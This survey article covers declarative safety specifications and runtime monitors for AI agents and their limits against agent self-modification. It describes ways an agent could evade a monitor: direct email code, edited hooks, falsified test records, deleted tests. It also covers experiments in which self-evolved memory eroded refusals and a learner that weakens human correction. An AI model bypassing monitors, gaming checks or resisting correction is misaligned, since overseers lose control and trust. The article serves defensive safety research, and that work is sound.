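# Declarative safety specifications for AI agents and their use against self-modification

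## What are declarative specifications and self-modifying agents?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions such as reading files, running programs, sending email and changing database records. A declarative specification, which many researchers call a policy, is a set of formal statements about what the agent may, must or must not do. A separate program, the monitor, checks the agent's actions against the specification while the agent runs, and allows, blocks or changes them. If this works, people need to trust only the specification and the monitor, not the model's judgement.

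Some agents also make lasting changes to themselves, which is called self-modification. They write notes that shape later sessions, save new tools, and in a few systems rewrite the program that runs them. A specification may then fit the agent less well, because it was written for the earlier version. Researchers designed most specification languages to address other dangers, mainly breaches of company rules and prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a document or web page and the model treats it as an instruction. Fewer works address self-modification directly.

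### The agent loop

Agents of this kind run in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how it works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness, the software around the model, builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working directory and the user's request. It sends the prompt to the model, and the model returns text. If the text is an answer for the user, the turn ends. Otherwise it is a tool call, a request to run a named operation with given arguments. The most general tool in Codex is called "shell", and its arguments include a command, a working directory and a time limit. The harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds.

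The model only requests operations on files, and ordinary software carries them out. A monitor usually runs between these two steps, where it can intervene before a request takes effect.

Codex runs its own shell tool in a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections that a command can reach. But tools from MCP servers (external programs that connect to an agent through a common protocol) run outside that sandbox, and their makers have to supply their own safeguards. An MCP server can also change its list of tools during a conversation.

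### Rules, programs and instructions

Suppose a company wants its agent to send email only to colleagues. A programmer can write imperative code, a series of steps that extract the recipient's address from the proposed call, compare its domain with the company's, and raise an error if they differ. A declarative rule states only the condition, such as "permit send_email when the recipient's domain is the company's", and leaves the steps to a general engine that can evaluate any rule of that form. Alternatively, the company can ask the model in its prompt to email only colleagues.

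The function and the rule can block exactly the same emails. The case for the rule, according to Barke and Murali (2026) in *Agents as Software*, is the tools that come with a logic. They point out that anyone who wants to convey a requirement can use plain English, and anyone who knows how to check it can write the check as a program. Logics differ in how well a computer can reason about their statements automatically, how much computation it takes to decide whether those statements hold, and how far two specifications can be combined into one. The monitor in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), for instance, takes its rules in Datalog, a language of facts and if-then rules from which an engine derives the consequences. Its rules can refer to the model call that produced a message, or to the approvals behind an action.

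By contrast, a model can fail to follow the sentence in the prompt. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, loads a file of standing instructions called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session. According to Anthropic's manual, the file's contents are "context, not enforced configuration", strict compliance is not guaranteed, and the model may choose arbitrarily between two contradictory instructions. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says a model can fail to follow a prompted rule in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when a file it opened for its task contains a prompt injection. It recommends hooks or permission settings instead for anything that must never happen.

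A hook is typically a command that the harness runs at a fixed point in the loop, such as just before a tool call. If that command exits with code 2, the harness blocks the tool call. Anthropic describes this as deterministic control, since it doesn't depend on the model choosing to comply. A rule can be enforced without being declarative. Hooks are enforced, but they are usually scripts, so one has to read the code to find out what they permit. A setting that lists forbidden operations is both enforced and declarative.

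According to *Tether* (2026), many production harnesses have a second language model review each proposed command before it runs. Claude Code also offers hooks of this kind. The harness always acts on the second model's verdict, but text that misled the agent may well mislead that model too.

### Traces, properties and checks

A monitor needs only the email itself to apply a rule about a single email. Many requirements concern what happened earlier, and for these the monitor keeps a trace, which is the sequence of actions and results so far. For example, a trace might record that the agent opened report.txt, received its text, and sent an email. A trace always omits some things, so someone has to decide what it records. Barke and Murali give the example of a rule that an agent must not acquire a resource twice without releasing it in between. The agent acquires the resource and then delegates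 the work on it to a sub-agent. One logging method places the parent's release before the sub-agent starts and another places it after the sub-agent finishes, so the same run satisfies the rule in one log and breaks it in the other.

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens. Formally, φ is a safety property if every trace that violates φ has a finite opening stretch *p* such that every continuation of *p* also violates φ. "Never email a confidential file to an outside address" is a safety property because once the email is sent, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. "Answer every customer eventually" is not one, because however long a customer has waited, the answer could still come. A monitor can observe only what has happened so far, so it can detect a violation of the first requirement but not of the second. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi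 and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more loosely, for any formula about an agent's plan in a temporal logic (a logic with operators such as "always" and "until").

Default deny is the convention of forbidding any action that no rule permits. Barke and Murali show what can go wrong without it. In their example, a specification covers only reading and sending email, and an agent reads an email, leaks a password and then sends a proper reply. No rule mentions passwords, so a monitor that allows everything the rules don't forbid would allow the leak. Under default deny, the monitor would block the leak because no rule permits it.

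A check is sound if it never accepts a violation, and complete if it never rejects anything that meets the requirement. Suppose an agent must delete nothing outside its project folder. A check that accepts only a short list of read-only commands is sound but not complete, because it also stops the agent from deleting its own temporary files. A check that rejects only direct delete commands aimed at an outside path is complete but not sound, because it would accept a Python script that deletes the same file. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies from 2022 to 2026 and found no approach that combined soundness and completeness with scalability, semantic grounding (roughly, formal terms that match the real situation) and an agent that remains useful.

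### The reference monitor

The idea of placing a small checker between untrusted programs and everything they might access is more than fifty years old. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Some of them could write and run their own programs, so a malicious user could attack the operating system, on which all the security depended. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported that an expert panel favoured a reference monitor, which checks every reference by any program to any other program, data or device against a list of authorised kinds of reference. This list is already a small declarative specification. It can be pictured as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and privileges such as "read" or "execute" in the cells.

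Anderson attached three conditions to the mechanism that does the checking:

1. It must always be invoked. The usual name for this is complete mediation (nothing to do with a complete check in the sense above).
2. It must be tamper-proof.
3. It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness one can assure.

A checker that an attacker can alter protects nothing. Anderson argues that, under the first condition, any programs for which the check is suspended belong to the security apparatus, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. Engineers now call this whole apparatus the trusted computing base, which includes everything that must work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The mechanism must be small because all the security depends on it, and somebody must be able to establish that it works in every case. Anderson did not think that hired attackers could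 establish this. Even after the owners repair the flaws such a team finds, nobody knows whether others remain, and the state of the system is also unknown if the team finds nothing.

The Honeywell HIS 635, a commercial machine of the time, shows how a system can fall short. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, which made it a kind of reference monitor. But programs had to call the operating system, GCOS III, to read or write data, and most of GCOS III ran with the memory check suspended, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III is counted as the checker, it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Attackers had also broken into it several times, which Anderson took as sufficient evidence that it could not protect itself.

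Declarative specifications for agents have to meet these three conditions, and papers on several recent systems cite them by name. *Causality Laundering* (2026) claims that its monitor, ARM, meets all three. ARM is the only route between the model's client and the tool server, runs in its own process, and consists of four layers of deterministic checks that an engineer can test one at a time. It provides complete mediation only if the installation leaves no other path to the tools.

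*Kairos* (2026) raises the harder objection that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls receives only the actions the agent declares. If the agent asks the shell to run a script, it declares one action, but the script may perform fifty. Kairos therefore monitors input and output on the host machine, behind an isolation layer that leaves the agent no other channel. *Tether* infers actions such as reading, copying or uploading a file from system calls, the requests that a running program makes to the operating system. Monitoring at this depth covers more of what the agent does, but the meaning of each action is harder to recover. Whether an upload is legitimate often depends on where the data came from and what the user wanted. At this level, a monitor can only approximate the data's origin and cannot specify the user's intent in advance.

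Designs usually assume that the monitor cannot be tampered with. *Agenra* (2026), which presents a language for authorising tool calls, lets the agent call the execution interface but not change the policy or issue approvals, and it requires that someone protect the monitor and the path to the tools from modification. A small compiled core checks each call, and its functions have proofs in Lean, a language for writing programs and theorems about them. A guarantee about the whole system also depends on the parts outside the core, which are the Python translation of the policy, the transport of messages and the connection to the tools. Even a perfect monitor cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the specification.

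### What an agent can change about itself

Classical program analysis assumes that a program stays the same between being analyzed and being run. Barke and Murali list this among the assumptions that do not carry over cleanly to agents, since an agent may revise its memory, plans, instructions or generated code and then behave differently. How much this matters depends on what the agent changes.

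The most ordinary kind of self-modification is a change to an agent's instructions and memory. Claude Code's auto memory feature, on by default in local sessions, lets the model save notes for itself about the user's preferences, corrections it has received, project decisions, and where to look things up. The harness loads up to the first 200 lines of the index to these notes at the start of every later conversation. This changes the text the next session starts with, but not the program or the model. The agent can save notes without approval, although the user can read, edit or delete the files afterwards.

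An agent can also add to its tools and saved skills. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the infrastructure that developers provide from the code that agents create, revise and keep during a task, such as temporary tools, tests and reusable skills. In Claude Code, a skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and other resources that the model loads when a task calls for it. One setting of the /init command makes the agent explore a project and draft new instructions, skills and hooks, which the user reviews before the agent writes any files. Because hooks are a means of enforcement, the agent is drafting some of the checks on its own behavior.

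Changes to harness code go deeper. In *Exo*, Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) describe a system in which the agent, in the middle of a task, edits the program that assembles its prompts, implements its tools and manages its memory. (They call these procedures "policy", which is almost the reverse of the word's use for a specification.) They wanted to reduce costs. In standalone runs on long objectives in an online role-playing game, Exo cost 12 to 53 percent less in model use than Codex and another agent, Pi, and completed the tasks at the same rate. Some parts stay out of the agent's reach, including the stored credentials and a history that it can add to but not delete from. A component called the guardian decides whether an edited version takes effect. The guardian is a gate, which accepts or rejects proposed changes to the agent, whereas a monitor judges actions. By default,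 the guardian checks only that the new version builds. Krentsel and colleagues report that Exo is in production, with on the order of ten thousand tasks and five million messages.

Exo does not change the model's weights, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds to a prompt, and there is no comparable product that does. The design of the loop explains much of this. Codex, as Bolin describes it, sends requests to its model over a network, and the weights usually sit on the provider's servers. The agent could rewrite every file on the user's machine without changing the model. Changing the model requires further training, and a coding agent does not ordinarily have the access to run it.

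### A running example

One example is a coding agent that can edit files, run a project's tests, and commit, which means recording a version of the code in the project's history. Its specification allows a commit only if the tests have passed since the last edit. Anthropic gives a similar rule, "Run npm test before committing", as an example of a well-phrased instruction for CLAUDE.md ("npm test" starts the tests in a JavaScript project). For an instruction that must take effect before every commit, the manual recommends a hook. The agent in the example can also keep notes between sessions, save scripts as new tools, and, in some versions of the example, edit its own harness.

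## Why are specifications proposed as a defence against self-modification?

A review of an agent describes the agent as it was on the day of the review. Suppose the owner of the coding agent in the running example reads its instructions in March, tries it on a few hundred tasks and is satisfied. By April the agent has saved new notes and scripts, and in some versions of the example it has rewritten the code that assembles its prompts. Nobody has reviewed the agent with these changes. Specifications are proposed as a defence because they might constrain the April agent just as well as the March one.

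### The argument

The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A judgement about an agent's code, instructions or model applies to the version that someone examined. When the agent changes any of these, the judgement expires.
2. The agent affects the world only through its actions.
3. The monitor decides on each action by comparing it, and the trace so far, with the rules. Its decision does not depend on what produced the action.
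4. Therefore, whatever the monitor guarantees about the agent's actions still holds after the agent has changed itself.

In the running example, a commit reaches the monitor as a request, and the monitor checks the trace for a successful test run after the last edit. It applies the same check to the March agent and the April agent. If the April agent is worse, the monitor will block more of its requests and the agent will get less done, but it still can't commit untested code.

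Let *allowed(M)* be the set of traces that a monitor *M* lets through, and let *traces(A, M)* be the set of traces that an agent *A* can produce when all its actions pass through *M*. Then *traces(A, M)* ⊆ *allowed(M)* for every agent *A*. Because this holds for every agent, it also covers any agent *A′* that *A* becomes by modifying itself. A test result applies only to *A*, as does a proof about the agent's code (as in proof-carrying code, where a program arrives with a proof of its own safety). Someone has to redo the proof for each new version.

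Anderson's reference monitor was based on the same reasoning, since its check had to hold for any program a user might write. In this respect, a self-modifying agent is like a user who keeps writing new programs.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) builds this independence into its definition of a rule, which it calls a policy. A policy is a function π(*A*, *P*, *s\**, Σ) that gives the probability that the proposed action *s\** is a violation. *A* is only the agent's registered identity, with details such as its owner and purpose. *P* is the trace so far, and Σ holds facts shared across all of an organisation's agents, such as which agent has opened which confidential data. The model's weights and reasoning are not inputs. The function must also be deterministic, so that an auditor with the same inputs can reproduce every decision.

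One example policy does depend on what the agent is made of. When someone registers an agent, the system stores a hash of its definition, a short code that changes if the definition changes. At the start of each task, the monitor recomputes the hash and rejects the agent if it has changed, so any revision of the prompt or tools requires a new registration. This policy detects self-modification rather than continuing to apply after it. If an agent edits itself during a task, the monitor doesn't detect the change until the next task begins. And if the definition includes the agent's notes, an agent that takes notes in every session must be registered again every session.

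The numbered argument doesn't require the rules to be declarative. A script on a separate machine that blocked untested commits would survive changes to the agent equally well. When the agent acquires a new tool, though, its owner has to work out what the existing rules permit it to do with that tool, and declarative rules make this easier because a person can read them and an engine can analyse them.

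### Conditions the argument leaves out

The conclusion in step 4 follows from the earlier steps only if three further conditions hold, and a self-modifying agent can undermine each of them.

Every action with an effect must pass through the monitor. Kaptein and colleagues describe an agent that writes a helper function to send email directly, although its owner had provided an email tool under the monitor's control. The monitor still correctly evaluates every request it receives, but the email bypasses it. An engineer can check a fixed agent for such routes once, but a self-modifying agent can open new ones after the check. Kaptein and colleagues concede that interception is "an architectural assumption, not a proven invariant" for agents that can run code, and they list complete enforcement under self-modification as an open problem. They advise restricting code execution or confining it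 to a sandbox.

The agent must also be unable to change the rules or the monitor. If the monitor in the running example is a hook in the harness, and the agent may edit the harness, self-modification can replace the monitor along with the agent. The formula becomes *traces(A′, M′)* ⊆ *allowed(M′)*, which is still true but guarantees nothing useful, since *M′* may allow everything. The trace needs the same protection. If the harness records the test results, an edited harness could record a success that never happened, and an intact monitor would then allow the commit.

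Finally, the rules must describe the harm, because self-modification can lead an agent to defeat a rule's purpose without violating the rule. Suppose the April agent has learned that deleting the difficult tests is the quickest way to get a successful test run. The remaining tests have passed since the last edit, so the commit satisfies the rule. The rule was a good proxy for working code only because the March agent left the tests alone.

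Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not model the monitor and plan around it. In March 2026 they thought this reasonable because, in their view, agents had no lasting model of themselves across tasks and no incentive to circumvent the rules, but they called the assumption fragile. An agent with long-term memory and access to its own violation scores could learn to reach a forbidden result through steps that each score low.

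The argument is valid once the three conditions are added. It shows that a monitor's guarantee still holds after the agent changes, as long as the changes leave intact the monitor, its rules and its ability to observe the agent's actions. It also shows that the guarantee is useful as long as the rules still describe what people want to prevent.

### How agents get worse without an attacker

The argument would matter little in practice if agents seldom became less safe by changing themselves. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests whether self-improvement makes agents less safe, and uses "misevolution" for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. In the paper's formal description, an agent has four components that can change: its model, memory, tools and workflow (the arrangement of steps and model calls it uses for a task). After each task, an update function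 produces new components from the current ones, the record of the task and the feedback. The update typically aims to improve performance and may not take safety into account.

Shao and colleagues ran experiments on each component and then tried countermeasures for most of them. The table gives one result for each.

| What the agent changed | What the experiment measured | Before | After | After the countermeasure |
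|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights, by training on tasks the model had set itself | Share of safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory, with lessons from programming tasks | Share of harmful coding requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Tools, which the agent made and later reused | Share of cases with an unsafe outcome, average of eight models | No baseline | 65.5% | Not tested |
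| Workflow, optimised for programming tasks | Share of harmful coding requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

The memory result is the most relevant to deployed agents, because the model's weights did not change. An agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large programming model, worked through three rounds of ordinary software problems and condensed its experience into strategies. With these strategies in its prompt, it refused far fewer harmful requests, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules reduced that share only to 13.1 percent.

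A second memory experiment used 40 constructed cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each contained a history of past actions with their ratings, followed by a new query. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose what had earned good ratings over what the user needed in more than 60 percent of cases. In one case, a person had been shot, and the medical agent offered reassurance and suggested breathing deeply. Without the memory, none of the models gave an unsafe response. When Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service, the agent's behaviour stayed stable until it collapsed at round 60. Shortly before, the agent had received a high rating for granting an unreasonable refund, and it went on to associate refunds with high ratings.

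In the tests of tools, the agent received two similar tasks in turn. In one pair, it first had to extract an archive to a given folder, and might write and save a tool to do so. It then had to extract another archive, which might contain a malicious path leading out of the folder to the system's password file. The share of the 25 such cases that ended unsafely ranged from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 percent for GPT-4o. In about half of the unsafe outcomes the tool itself was vulnerable, and in the others the agent used a sound tool without the necessary checks. The paper's introduction gives the unsafe share as "over 76%", but in the detailed results 76 percent is the figure for the worst model. Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool before the agent saves it and having a second model check it again before reuse, but they tested neither step.

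They also tested whether agents would adopt outside code with hidden malicious parts. No model refused more than 7.28 percent of the 371 samples. Adding an instruction to assess safety first raised refusals to about 69 percent in two models. Because this test involves an attacker, it is not evidence that agents deteriorate by themselves.

The workflow experiment shows how a change that looks harmless can do damage. An optimiser searched for the arrangement of steps that solved the most programming problems, and the best one it found was to generate three solutions and choose between them. The choosing step tended to pick the more detailed solution. For a harmful request, it could therefore pick malicious code that actually communicated with an attacker's server over code that only simulated the communication with printed text.

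These rates come from cases that the researchers built to contain a trap, so they do not measure how often agents would run into one in ordinary use. Each tool case counts for four percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models tested, also judged whether tool outcomes were unsafe.

In February 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues repeated the memory and tool experiments on 11 newer models in a risk report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. The replication was not independent, because the report comes from the same Shanghai laboratory as the earlier study, shares some of its authors, and has the same numbers of cases. In customer service, ten of the 11 models gave unsafe responses in 90 to 100 percent of cases with the memory, compared with 0 to 10 percent without it. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which gave none in any of the four fields. A safety reminder helped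 unevenly, reducing GPT-5.2's unsafe responses from 100 percent to zero in sales but leaving them at 100 percent in customer service.

Reusing self-made tools led to unsafe outcomes in 24 percent of cases for GPT-5.2 and up to 56 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. With a reminder, the rate fell to 16 percent for Gemini 3 Pro, stayed at 40 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and rose from 40 to 52 percent for Kimi K2. Liu and colleagues report that all these rates were zero before the agents could modify themselves. But their measure counts only cases in which the agent reuses a stored tool, so an agent with no stored tools scores zero by definition. The comparison therefore does not show whether a new script written for the second task would have been safer.

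The same report also includes a case in which self-modification made agents more resistant to attack. Liu and colleagues let agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, spend 48 hours on Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents. Some of the agents rewrote their SOUL file, which holds their core behavioural instructions. Liu and colleagues then ran four models with one of the rewritten files, and 30 prompt injection attacks succeeded less often against all four. The success rate against Qwen3-32B fell from 53 to 33 percent, but for two of the other models only one fewer attack succeeded. Liu and colleagues think the forum explains this, since 38 of its 100 most popular posts were about safety or attacks. If so, self-modification can make an agent safer or less safe, depending on what it reads and what earns it good feedback.

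All this supports the claim that a judgement about an agent does not stay valid, but neither group tested whether a specification would have prevented the harm. A rule that permits a refund only after a customer has asked for one would stop an agent from offering refunds unprompted. A rule that confines file writes to the working folder would stop the malicious archive, provided the monitor receives each file write and not just the call to the agent's saved tool. But no rule about tool calls would apply to the reply to the person who had been shot, because that reply was an answer in a conversation. Similarly, a monitor could stop an agent from running malicious code, but it would have to inspect the model's answers to stop the agent from writing such code.

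### Why not put the rule inside the agent?

An alternative would be to protect a rule within the agent's own program, for example with code that rejects any edit to it. According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a July 2026 preprint by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, no such protection can be unconditional in a program that can rewrite all of its source.

The result concerns an idealised program that contains a full description of its own source code, from which it can rebuild that source exactly. The program runs in a loop. A simulator *f_T* runs the program's source *e* for at most *T* steps, an evaluator *V* assesses the record of that run, and a modifier *M* produces the next version:

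*e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))*

The next version then runs in place of the old one. The proof assumes that *f_T*, *V* and *M* always finish with an answer, and that nothing outside the program prevents it from writing to any part of itself. Kleene's second recursion theorem, a classical result about programs that refer to their own code, guarantees that such programs exist.

Zhang and colleagues derive from these assumptions that the program can reach any source code in a finite number of steps. It can even replace the part of itself that does the modifying, by storing the new version as inert data, redirecting execution to it, and then overwriting the old version. They conclude that a safety rule in the source has no structural protection. Code that vetoes edits to the rule doesn't help, because it is also part of the source, so the program can remove the veto and then the rule. Unconditional protection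 requires a boundary outside the program, where the program cannot write.

The claim is only that a program could, in principle, remove its rules. A program with a strict evaluator may never take the steps that would lead it to remove them.

The proof also appears to establish less than the theorem claims. The paper's definition requires each step to use the evaluator and modifier stored in the program at that point, but the proof substitutes an evaluator that accepts everything and a modifier that runs through all possible contents in turn. Under the definition, a program whose stored modifier always returns the source unchanged will keep its rules forever, so it can't reach every source code. It is still true, though weaker than the theorem, that a rule inside a program that can rewrite itself lasts only as long as the program's own operators don't change it, and nothing about the program's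 form prevents them from doing so.

Current agents do not meet these assumptions. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that deployed language models have full access to their own weights or control over them, and Exo, which edits its harness mid-task, cannot change its model or delete its history. For such agents, a rule avoids the weakness described above if it is stored on a machine that the agent cannot write to, rather than in a file it can edit. Zhang and colleagues also write that human and institutional oversight is currently the only boundary of the required kind. Their proof doesn't support this, because it also allows for an external runtime or hardware, and a well-isolated monitor would qualify.

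### Where the proposal comes from

Well before language models, researchers dealt with agents that change in their work on logic-based agents, whose behaviour is defined by logical rules. From the early 2010s, Stefania Costantini's work on self-checking agents gave them meta-rules, which are rules about the agent's own behaviour and its other rules. The agent evaluates the meta-rules while it runs and can correct itself when one fails. The motive was close to the first step of the argument above, since certifying an agent before deployment is not enough if it keeps learning afterwards. But these agents check themselves, so the guarantee holds only if they leave the meta-rules unchanged.

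Stringer, Cardoso and colleagues (2020) proposed a narrower kind of change in *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning*. The agents revise their descriptions of what their actions do, for example when wear reduces a robot's abilities, but do not rewrite the rules that bind them.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broader programme, "guaranteed safe AI", which is about guarantees for AI systems in general and does not start from self-modification. It combines a safety specification with a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to that model. The world model matters for the condition that the rules describe the harm. A rule about tool calls forbids certain requests, so its writer must know which requests cause damage. With a world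 model, a specification can refer to the damage itself, although this only helps if the model is accurate.

Work from 2026 explicitly cites self-modification as a reason for runtime rules. Kaptein and colleagues list it among five properties that make agents hard to govern. The other four are that agents can act differently on the same task, choose their tools as they go, have runs of varying length, and interact with each other. They give self-modification a minor role, calling it "an emerging rather than universal concern", because most agents that companies were using at the time could not run arbitrary code. None of their three main scenarios involves an agent that changes itself. The scenarios are a planted instruction in a support ticket, a report emailed outside the company after the agent has read confidential data, and a leak between two departments that must not share information.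 The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and at least two of its authors are affiliated with Kyvvu, a company that develops a monitor of the kind they recommend.

Most of the specification languages come from work on other problems. AgentSpec, a language for runtime constraints on single agents, addresses risky actions in settings such as code execution, household robots and driving. Progent limits which tools an agent may call and with what arguments, mainly as a defence against prompt injection. Agenra authorises tool calls. These languages may well be useful against self-modification too, since a monitor that does not depend on what produced an action works the same way whether the cause was a planted instruction or a bad lesson in the agent's memory. But a low rate of successful prompt injections shows only how well a monitor protects an agent whose tools and harness stay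 fixed, not how well it would protect one that can write itself a new way to send email.

### The case for securing the agent itself

Some researchers think that rules on actions miss the main problem, and that safety has to lie in what the agent values or how it learns. In *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) argue that it lies in how the agent learns. They argue that monitors and tests check what the agent does now, while long-run safety depends on whether people can still correct the agent after it has changed itself. They call an agent teachable if it can still take in new information from people, including corrections, new constraints and new goals, after any sequence of self-modifications that its owners permit.

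In a minimal example, a learner responds to two signals, task reward and human correction. Over time it edits its own update rule so that correction counts for less and less while reward counts as much as before. It keeps getting better at its task and looks competent from outside, but the same amount of correction now changes it very little. If correction tends to lower its reward, edits that weaken correction will look like improvements, so this can happen even if the learner has no goal of resisting correction. A monitor that judges actions may find nothing to block, because the learner may never take a forbidden action.

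The evidence is thin so far. Wang and colleagues offer a small synthetic study and do not claim to have validated their account on deployed systems. They also cite loss of plasticity, a known effect in which a neural network gradually loses its ability to learn from new data. They do not reject runtime control, and Wang is also an author of MI9, a framework for it. They argue that a self-modifying agent must both behave acceptably now and remain correctable later.

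*Layered Mutability (2026)* argues that people cannot safely govern a self-modifying agent through controls at its surface if deeper parts of the agent determine what it does. It warns that an agent's internal conditions can change faster than anyone can adequately observe them. The paper draws on a small number of systems and describes its experiment as preliminary. Its claim is also ambiguous about what governing an agent means. A monitor at the surface can be enough if the aim is to ensure that the agent never performs certain actions, whatever happens underneath, provided that those actions reach the monitor, but it is not enough to ensure that the agent keeps pursuing what its owners want.

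Defenders of specifications have a reasonable reply to Wang and colleagues. When an agent no longer responds to correction, its owner can change the rules instead, and a new rule applies whether or not the agent cooperates. The owner of a deployed agent can often undo the self-modification as well, since most self-modification today consists of notes, scripts and harness code. Restoring last month's files removes whatever the agent has learned since. However, someone has to notice the problem first, and an agent whose actions are constantly blocked is safe but not very useful.

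An agent's values can weaken with experience, which is a problem for the view that safety must come from good values. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, the model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests weakened after only three rounds of ordinary programming. The agent's experience does not weaken rules kept outside it, but values cover far more situations than any list of rules, including the conversation with the person who had been shot. This is a good reason to use both, and to check the values again after the agent has changed.

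## How do the languages say which single actions are allowed?

An owner who wants to keep a rule outside the agent has to write it in a language that a monitor can evaluate. With the simplest of these languages, the monitor checks one proposed action at a time, using the tool's name, its arguments and sometimes who made the request. These simple languages differ most in what happens to an action that no rule mentions. That difference matters more than the notation if the agent may later get new tools.

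### AgentSpec

In AgentSpec, the language that Wang, Poskitt and Sun presented in *AGENTSPEC* (2025), a specification consists of one or more rules, and each rule has three working parts:

- The trigger is the event at which the monitor consults the rule. It can be an action that is about to run, a change in the state of the agent's surroundings, the end of the task, or an event particular to one field, such as a red light for a self-driving car.
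- The check is a list of conditions, each of them true or false. The writer can negate a condition, but the grammar has no "or", so alternatives need separate rules or a new condition.
- The enforcement is what the monitor does if every condition in the check is true.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son and often receives money, so the transfer should go ahead without fuss. But the user may also know other people called Bob, and the agent might pick the wrong one. The rule reads:

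```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The first line names the rule. The second makes the monitor check the rule whenever the agent is about to use the Transfer tool. The exclamation mark in the third line means "not", so the condition is true if the recipient is not a family member. If it is true, the fourth line makes the monitor pause and ask the user, who can approve or stop the transfer. The last line closes the rule. If the money is going to the son, the condition is false and the transfer proceeds.

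The rule does not define who counts as a family member. That is left to "is_to_family_member", a Python function that someone has to write, which can take the user's request and the trace as input and returns true or false. A reader can see from the rule what its writer intended, but has to read the function to find out what the monitor will do. If the function only matches "Bob" against a list of relatives' first names, a new employee called Bob will get the money without anyone being asked. AgentSpec is therefore declarative only in its outer form, and most of the difficult decisions are made in ordinary code.

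A rule can use four kinds of enforcement. It can prompt the user, as above, or have the model re-examine its plan. It can also run an action that the rule's writer set in advance, such as slowing a car down, or stop the agent.

The second of these returns the decision to a model. The monitor tells the model that its planned action violates a rule, and the model proposes a corrected action. In the formal definition, the agent then carries out the corrected action without another check, although in the informal description the monitor re-evaluates the situation after every action. Either way, this weakens the case for specifications as a defence against self-modification, because that case relied on decisions that do not depend on what produced the action. If an agent's saved notes recommend a harmful shortcut, those notes would still be in its prompt when it re-examines the shortcut.

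AgentSpec also has no default deny, so an action that triggers no rule runs. An owner can approximate default deny by writing a rule that checks every action before it runs and blocks any tool not on a list. Without such a rule, the rules written for older tools don't apply to any tool the agent acquires later.

### How well hand-written rules worked

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on a programming agent, a household robot and a self-driving car, using rules they wrote or adapted by hand. They separately tested rules written by a model.

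For the programming agent they used RedCode-Exec, a collection of 750 risky instructions in 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files or opening a connection that lets an outsider control the machine. They wrote one rule per category. The agent planned to run Python code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these runs, or 79 percent. The paper reports over 90 percent. Leaving out two categories, in which the agent's code did not contain the bug the instruction asked for, removes 58 runs and gives 333 of 364, or 91 percent, which would match the reported figure. Most of the remaining misses came from one category, side-channel vulnerabilities (code that gives away secrets indirectly, for example through how long it takes to run), where the rules flagged only 3 of 25 runs.

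When the rules flagged a run, the monitor asked the user what to do, and the researchers played the user. They stopped 275 flagged runs and let 58 proceed because they judged the code harmless (the number is the same as above by coincidence). Those 58 included all 24 runs in the category "unsafe deserialization", every one of which the rules had flagged. If a less expert or less patient person answered, the share of dangerous code that runs could be quite different.

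Such checks can be rough. One rule prompts the user to inspect any program that both requests a web page from an address outside an approved list and writes something to the output. The rule checks the program's source code for these two actions but does not establish that the output came from the page, so a program that fetches an unapproved page and prints only "done" also triggers it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that tracing the data through the program would be more accurate, but consider their version sufficient as an initial safeguard.

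The household robot's tasks came from SafeAgentBench, which pairs hazardous instructions with safe ones. Without AgentSpec, the robot carried out between 0 and 79 percent of the hazardous tasks, depending on which of ten kinds of hazard they involved. With AgentSpec, it carried out none. It also completed slightly fewer safe tasks, 54.3 percent compared with 58.6 percent. Twelve rules covered 250 hazardous cases, and a single rule about pouring liquids covered 96 of them. That rule lets the robot pour only onto listed objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. It works like default deny for pouring, blocking laptops, toasters and sockets without listing them, which probably explains why it covers so many cases.

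For the car, Wang and colleagues used eight scenarios in which the driving software Apollo had broken a traffic law or failed to finish its journey. With rules adopted from an earlier project on repairing these scenarios, the car complied in every run. The rules adjusted the driving instead of simply blocking it. For example, when a vehicle ahead came closer than 10 metres, one rule reset the distances for following, yielding and overtaking. Since the rules came from the project that had collected the scenarios, the result shows that AgentSpec can express them but gives little indication of how a car would perform in other scenarios.

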